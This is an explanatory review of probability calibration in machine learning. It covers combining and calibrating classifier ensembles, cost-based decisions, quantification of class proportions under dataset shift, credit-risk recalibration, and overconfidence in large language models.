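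They tried six ways of weighting the classifiers, and WCGINI and WCIMSE worked best. Judging by their names, WCGINI uses the Gini coefficient, which is 2 × AUC − 1, and WCIMSE uses the inverse of the MSE. If so, both favor good classifiers over bad ones more strongly than simpler weights do. For two classifiers with AUCs of 0.9 and 0.6, weights proportional to AUC would be 60% and 40%, while weights proportional to the Gini coefficient would be 80% and 20%. The Gini coefficient would also give no weight to a classifier that guesses at random, since its AUC is 0.5.

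Calibration can also affect the weights used to combine classifiers. A classifier that ranks well but is overconfident has a high MSE, so weighting by inverse MSE gives it too little influence until it is calibrated. However, a strictly increasing correction doesn't change its Gini coefficient.

The four authors also ran the experiments with and without a random classifier in the pool. Results were generally better without it, as one would expect, but the relative differences between methods were similar. The comparisons are therefore less likely to depend on a carefully chosen pool, although adding a single random classifier is a mild test when the weights nearly exclude it.

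The study recommends several arrangements of calibration and combination, and the worked examples suggest why a single arrangement might not suit every purpose. Calibrating the members helps someone who needs only a ranking, but a strictly increasing correction afterwards does not. Someone who will act on the probabilities themselves usually needs that correction as well.

The study's other main finding is that the authors' non-monotonic method, SBA, gave better results in combination than the monotonic methods tested. A likely reason is that monotonic calibration can only change how strongly B prefers the negative case in the first example, while SBA can use the attributes to reverse that preference where B is wrong. Each classifier then adds a better ranking to the average, as well as a more suitable spread.

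But SBA may also reduce the diversity that makes averaging useful. In Wagstaff and Dietterich's digit experiments it made the six classifiers nearly alike, so averaging them would bring little. They would also share most of their neighbours, so averaging would not remove the noise from using only ten. Much of SBA's advantage in combination may therefore come from improving each member separately. A useful control would calibrate the members monotonically and add an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier to the pool. That combination would have the same information about the attributes but use it only once.

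In 2013, Zhong and Kwok, in *Accurate Probability Calibration for Multiple Classifiers*, tested another way to overcome the limits of monotonic calibration without using the attributes. They trained four dissimilar classifiers (two support vector machines, a random forest and boosted trees) on 1,000 cases, calibrated each with isotonic regression on another 1,000 and tested on 10,000. They repeated this ten times on each of five datasets. The table gives mean Brier scores.

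| Dataset | Best single classifier | Plain average | AUC-weighted average | Joint method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ijcnn1 | 0.0288 | 0.0266 | 0.0257 | 0.0247 |
| covertype | 0.1596 | 0.1575 | 0.1572 | 0.1576 |
| real-sim | 0.0552 | 0.0571 | 0.0553 | 0.0534 |
| news20 | 0.0864 | 0.0917 | 0.0889 | 0.0850 |
| rcv1 | 0.0487 | 0.0435 | 0.0434 | 0.0427 |

The joint method combines and calibrates in one step. If classifiers holding at least 80% of the total weight rank one case at least as high as another, their final probabilities must follow that order. The method also brings the probabilities of cases closer together when the four classifiers give them similar scores. Within those constraints, it minimises squared error, as isotonic regression does.

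A weak classifier can evidently still hurt a combination after it has been calibrated. On news20 the random forest scored 0.1356 even after calibration, and the plain average was worse than the best single classifier. Weighting by AUC recovered part of the loss, and the joint method recovered all of it. However, the diversity of the classifiers mattered more than how they were combined. When Zhong and Kwok used three similar linear classifiers instead, the joint method came within 0.0003 of the plain average on every dataset. Their comparison doesn't include averages of uncalibrated classifiers or averages calibrated afterwards, so it doesn't show whether it is better to calibrate before or after averaging.

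### Ensembles of neural networks

Recent work on the order of the two steps mostly concerns deep ensembles. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several neural networks, usually of the same design, trained from different random starting points.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, found that an ensemble of well-calibrated members need not be well calibrated, and that if it is, it can't perform better than its members do on average. For accuracy, this follows because the highest probability in an average of the members' predictions is never greater than the mean of their highest probabilities. If the members are calibrated, that mean equals their average accuracy. If the ensemble is also calibrated, its accuracy equals the mean of its own highest probabilities, so it can't exceed the members' average accuracy. An ensemble of calibrated networks that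 exceeds that average must therefore be underconfident.

Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers confidence, which helps when the networks are overconfident, as uncalibrated networks often are. Calibrating each network first removes the overconfidence that would have offset this effect. This explains why, in Fredsgaard and Schmidt's *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025), fitting a separate temperature to each of four networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs improved the networks' calibration but worsened the ensemble's.

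Their alternative was a single temperature for all members, chosen to minimise the logarithmic loss of the average. This joint temperature improved the ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) on the photographs, a table of forest data and news articles, but could worsen it on a small dataset of graphs. Fredsgaard and Schmidt conclude that joint scaling is preferable to individual scaling, though the gains are often modest.

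The joint temperature complicates the choice between calibrating before and after averaging, because it is applied to the members before averaging but fitted to the result. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2020) lists it as a separate option, alongside no calibration, calibrating each network and calibrating the average. *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020) reports that applying the temperature before or after averaging makes little difference, though before is slightly better in most cases. Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found the two joint versions comparable. For these ensembles, fitting the correction to the average seems to matter much more than where in the calculation it is applied.

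The same principle extends to training. Fredsgaard and Schmidt compared stopping each network when its own validation loss stopped improving with stopping all the networks when the ensemble's loss stopped improving. Joint stopping let the networks train longer and generally made them less well calibrated individually, but it lowered the ensemble's error and logarithmic loss. Temperature scaling then brought no significant further benefit. Weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, gave more mixed results. Choosing it for the ensemble lowered the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.009 to 0.006 but raised it on the forest data from 0.001 to 0.004.

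Forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, show the underconfidence in practice. In *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), averaging left an ensemble's highest probabilities too low, mainly in forecasts up to five months ahead. The ensemble had fallen behind on logarithmic loss and the Brier score in these short-range forecasts, and temperature scaling corrected the deficit. The paper adds that the problem can affect any method that gains accuracy by averaging probabilities. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) notes that learned combination rules also generally fail to preserve calibration.

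These results support calibrating after combination, or at least taking the combination into account when calibrating. They are weaker evidence against calibrating the members first in the first worked example. Networks of one design tend to have similar accuracy and to be overconfident in similar ways, so none of them is likely to dominate the average unfairly. In a pool that mixes naive Bayes with a random forest, one member could more easily do so. For mixed pools it makes sense to calibrate both the members and the combination. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), which combines language models from two families, fits a temperature to each model and then another to the average.

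That paper also found that the second correction can fail on data from another source. On text like the training data, the average was underconfident and the best second temperature was below 1, as the theory predicts for calibrated members. On a collection from another source, the average was overconfident and the best temperature was above 1, so sharpening fitted to the original data would have made the estimates worse. The theory no longer applied, presumably because the members were no longer calibrated there.

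Averaging still seems worthwhile when the data change. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) built ensembles from random sets of three models and calibrated either the members before averaging or the average itself. Under shifted conditions, the ensembles were better calibrated than single models in both cases, and their Brier scores improved even more. But calibrating the average requires labelled cases similar to those it will be used on, and a calibration set taken from the training source may not provide them.

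## Using the probabilities: decisions with costs and estimates of class proportions

In their handbook chapter, Ramírez-Quintana and her co-authors give three reasons for wanting calibrated confidence. It lets decision-makers weigh risks and costs, lets other models use the estimates safely, and gives each prediction a score for how far to trust it.

The decisions in Bella Sanjuán's thesis are mostly about which products a company should offer to which customers. Suppose one model gives a customer a 0.2 probability of buying a product that earns €30, and another gives the same customer a 0.5 probability of buying a product that earns €10. The expected profits are €6 and €5, so the company offers the first product. If only 10% of the customers given 0.2 by the first model buy that product, its expected profit is €3 and the company has made the wrong offer.

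The same arithmetic applies to a single yes-or-no decision. Suppose a missed case costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1. If the probability of a positive case is p, acting costs 1 − p on average and not acting costs 9p, so acting has the lower expected cost when p exceeds 0.1. If a model estimates p as 0.05 when the true rate is 0.15, the decision will be not to act, which has an expected cost of 9 × 0.15 = 1.35, compared with 0.85 for acting.

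A calibration error does no harm if it leaves the estimate on the right side of the threshold. If the model had estimated 0.4 for these cases, the decision would have been correct. But if the cost of a false alarm triples, the threshold rises to 0.25. The estimate of 0.4 still leads to action, which now has an expected cost of 2.55, compared with 1.35 for not acting. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that calibrated estimates adapt easily to changed costs, since only the threshold has to be moved.

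### Counting without labels

Some decisions depend only on how many cases belong to a class. For example, a car rental company negotiating with a new supplier may want to know how many of the cars on offer will be unacceptable before it judges any particular car. Quantification is the task of estimating class proportions in a new, unlabelled set of cases. George Forman introduced it to machine learning under that name in 2005.

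The obvious way to estimate a class proportion, classifying every case and counting the positives, is biased unless the misses and false alarms cancel. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of the positive cases and wrongly marks 10% of the negative ones as positive. If a third of the cases are positive, the errors cancel. If only 5% are positive, the classifier correctly marks 4% of all cases as positive and wrongly marks another 9.5%, so the estimate is 13.5%. If 80% are positive, the estimate is 66%. The same classifier therefore overestimates the proportion when it is below a third and underestimates it when it is above.

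Forman's adjusted count subtracts the false positive rate from the counted share and divides the result by the difference between the true and false positive rates. In this example, (0.135 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) gives the correct 5%. According to the textbook *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023), epidemiologists used this correction as early as 1966 to estimate how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test.

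Counting treats estimates of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. Averaging the estimates over the cases, as David Lewis had suggested in 1995, would keep the difference. Forman rejected the idea without testing it, arguing that probabilities calibrated on the training data can't also be calibrated for data with a different class mix, which is where people need quantification.

Bella, Ferri and colleagues (2010), in *Quantification via Probability Estimators*, objected that earlier work had dismissed probabilities without a deep analysis. They proposed averaging the estimates and then rescaling the average:

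estimated proportion = (m − m₋) / (m₊ − m₋)

Here m is the mean estimate over the new cases, and m₊ and m₋ are the mean estimates over labelled positive and negative cases. If m is 0.3, m₋ is 0.2 and m₊ is 0.7, the estimated proportion of positives is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2) = 0.2. The formula works because a batch with a share π of positives should have a mean estimate of 0.7π + 0.2(1 − π), which equals 0.3 only when π is 0.2.

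Forman's objection is correct for the plain average. If a model's mean predicted probability is m₊ = 0.7 for positive cases and m₋ = 0.2 for negative cases, its overall average is right when 40% of cases are positive, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4. When the true share falls to 20%, the average falls only to 30%, a drop of 10 points instead of 20. The average changes by m₊ − m₋ times the true change, so dividing its change by that difference corrects the error.

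The rescaled version doesn't strictly need calibrated estimates. If the model halved every probability, the three means would be 0.15, 0.1 and 0.35, and the estimated proportion would still be 0.2. Esuli and colleagues describe a more general result from 2019: with unlimited data, any score whose class means differ gives the right proportion in this formula, as long as only the class proportions have changed. Forman's adjusted count is the special case where the score is 0 or 1.

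Better estimates still help with limited data, because the formula magnifies noise less when the class means are further apart. If chance puts m off by 0.02, the estimated proportion is off by 0.2 when the class means are 0.1 apart, but by only 0.04 when they are 0.5 apart. The four authors define the class means on the training set, where an overfitted model separates the classes too well. If the training means were 0.8 and 0.1 but the true ones 0.7 and 0.2, the example would give 29% instead of 20%. The textbook's version avoids this by cross-validation, which scores each labelled case with a model not trained on it.

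### When the class means move

The method assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, although only the means have to. A change in class proportions that meets this assumption is usually called prior probability shift or label shift. The assumption is reasonable if a disease becomes more common but patients who have it look the same as before. If the new patients are also more severely ill, and the positives now have a mean score of 0.8, a batch with 20% positives has a mean score of 0.32 and the method estimates 24%.

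The error can be much larger when the population changes instead. Suppose a disease affects 80% of old patients and 20% of young ones, and a model gives exactly those probabilities. It was trained on equal numbers of old and young patients, so m₊ is 0.68 and m₋ is 0.32. In a new batch, only 10% of patients are old, but the risk at each age is unchanged. The true share of patients with the disease is 26%, and the plain average is also 26%. The rescaled estimate is (0.26 − 0.32)/0.36, or about −17%.

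This second kind of change is covariate shift, where the attributes change but the probability of each class given the attributes does not. Moreo notes that the plain average of well-calibrated estimates is accurate in this case. *Cuantificacion EVIA* (2025), teaching slides from AEPIA, the Spanish association for artificial intelligence, also calls the plain average optimal for one type of problem, though it lists the same biases for it as for classify and count. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires knowing, or guessing, why the class mix changed.

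*Aggregative quantification for regression* (Bella, Ferri and colleagues, 2014), a later paper by the same four authors, doesn't distinguish these two situations. It calls both "distribution shift", and justifies building on a predictive model by saying that the probability of an outcome given the attributes stays the same. The plain average works under that assumption, but their rescaling generally requires a different one.

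A negative estimate, or one above 100%, can at least signal that the assumption has failed, though noise alone can produce one when the class is rare. The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces the estimate with 0 or 1. Esuli and colleagues dislike this and suggest passing the estimates for all classes through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive ones adding up to 1. But a softmax also changes estimates that were fine, turning proportions of 0.2 and 0.8 into 0.35 and 0.65, so clipping seems less harmful.

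### The evidence and the link with calibration

The 2010 study measured the squared error of the estimated proportions and compared its results with those of Forman's methods, most of which choose a special classification threshold before counting. Bella and colleagues wrote in 2010 that the rescaled average "does perform reasonably well" and that probabilities give a richer view of the problem than a threshold does. In 2014 they described the same results as a significant improvement over Forman's methods.

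Later evidence gives less support to such a general claim. Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich (2021), in *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, compared 24 methods on more than 40 datasets and found that no method was generally best. The best-performing group included Median Sweep, which takes the median of the adjusted counts over all thresholds and had been the best threshold method in Forman's own work.

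Bella Sanjuán's thesis connects quantification with what it calls global calibration, which is the class-distribution sense of calibration in the handbook chapter. If a model's estimates are calibrated over the whole new batch, their average equals the class proportion, and no rescaling is necessary. But calibration always refers to a particular dataset, as Bella and colleagues note in a footnote to the 2014 paper. They add that calibrating for the training set may be useless when the new data differ. Here they come close to conceding Forman's point, although rescaling was their answer to it.

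Moreo has since proved that a perfect solution to either problem, calibration or the estimation of class proportions, would solve the other. Averaging perfectly calibrated estimates gives the class proportion. Conversely, one could apply a perfect quantifier to all the cases that share an estimate and replace that estimate with the proportion it returns. Real quantifiers need large batches and stable assumptions, so the equivalence is mainly useful as a source of new methods. Moreo adapted methods from each field to the other and found that they were often competitive with methods designed for the task.

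The 2014 paper extends quantification to regression, where the aim is to estimate the average or the whole distribution of a number. Regression models tend to predict values closer to the middle than the true ones. In a partly fictional example about birth weights, the training babies averaged 2.50 kg and the new ones 3.39 kg, but the model's predictions for the new ones averaged 2.98 kg. The paper's method divides the training outputs into bins, measures the model's average error in each, and corrects new predictions bin by bin.

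They tested this on 35 datasets with five regression techniques and 100 repetitions, drawing the test cases so that high values were over-represented. They measured error as the squared error of the estimated mean divided by the variance of the training outputs. It averaged 1.26 for reusing the training mean and 0.67 for averaging the model's predictions. One overall correction, the closest analogue of the methods for classification, didn't help (0.70). The best version with bins reached 0.40 and beat averaging the predictions on 29 datasets. It multiplied each bin's training error by five. They had chosen this factor using ten of the same datasets and tested only upward shifts, so it might suit other data less well.

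### Later methods and changed class proportions

The two methods of 2010 are now standard in quantification research, where the plain average is called "probabilistic classify and count" and the rescaled average "probabilistic adjusted classify and count", or PACC. Esuli and colleagues credit the four authors with the rescaled method and with the first use of the plain average for quantification. The manual page *PACC*, for an implementation in the programming language R, gives the method's original name and specifies calibrated scores as input.

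They are no longer the strongest methods, though. Moreo singles out two others, KDEy and an expectation-maximisation method from 2002. KDEy compares the whole distribution of the estimates with mixtures of the two class distributions, whereas PACC compares only means. The expectation-maximisation method corrects every estimate for the current guess at the class proportions, takes the average of the corrected estimates as the next guess, and repeats.

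The correction in that method is also useful on its own. Anyone who knows the new class proportion can multiply the odds of each estimate by the ratio of the new class odds to the old. In the earlier example the share of positives fell from 40% to 20%, so the ratio is 0.25/0.667 = 0.375. An estimate of 0.7 becomes 0.47, and an estimate of 0.2 becomes 0.086, which is below the threshold of 0.1 in the cost example, so the right decision changes.

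Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, shows that knowing the new proportion is not enough to determine the individual probabilities. In credit risk, a bank often has an estimate of how many borrowers will default but doesn't yet know which ones. In an artificial example with 17 rating grades, 1% of the original borrowers default and the target for the new portfolio is 5%. The odds correction gives an average probability of 6%, because the distribution of grades in the new portfolio doesn't fit any mixture of the old defaulters and non-defaulters. Multiplying every probability by a constant, with a cap at 1, gives 5% but implies that the AUC has risen from 0.80 to 0.95, for which there is no evidence.

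Tasche therefore prefers corrections that match the target proportion and also keep the AUC unchanged. The choice of correction affects a bank's capital requirements, which depend on how the risk is spread over borrowers as well as on its total. If the square root of each borrower's probability stands in for the requirement, the average is 0.132 under capped multiplication and about 0.19 under most of the methods that preserve the AUC. The example doesn't include true individual probabilities, so it can't show which answer is correct. Keeping the AUC fixed is another assumption, though often a cautious one for a bank. A good estimate from the 2010 method would supply the 5% target, but the bank would still have to choose how to distribute the risk over borrowers.

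### The confidence of language models

Large language models can give a confidence level with each answer, and recent studies find that it is usually too high. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that confidence exceeds accuracy on average. The models therefore fail even the weak test of matching average confidence to overall accuracy, in which overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the Brier score to evaluate the confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model did not have the best Brier score, though that score measures more than calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) attribute part of the overconfidence to training models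 to follow instructions. They also found that six open models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers attributed to the user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

All three reasons for calibration apply to language models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that users often have only the model's confidence to judge whether an answer is right, and that researchers rely on it when one model grades another's work. If a wrong answer costs 9 and a check that catches every error costs 1, a user should check whenever the chance of error exceeds one in nine. If a model gives its answers 0.95 confidence but is right 80% of the time, the user will skip the check, at an expected cost of 1.8 instead of 1. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists Platt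 scaling, temperature scaling and binning among the possible corrections. Before applying one, it is necessary to decide which probability to correct, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance that one particular answer is correct from the model's expected accuracy over repeated attempts at the question. A user needs the first to decide whether to trust an answer, and the second to decide whether to give the model the question at all.
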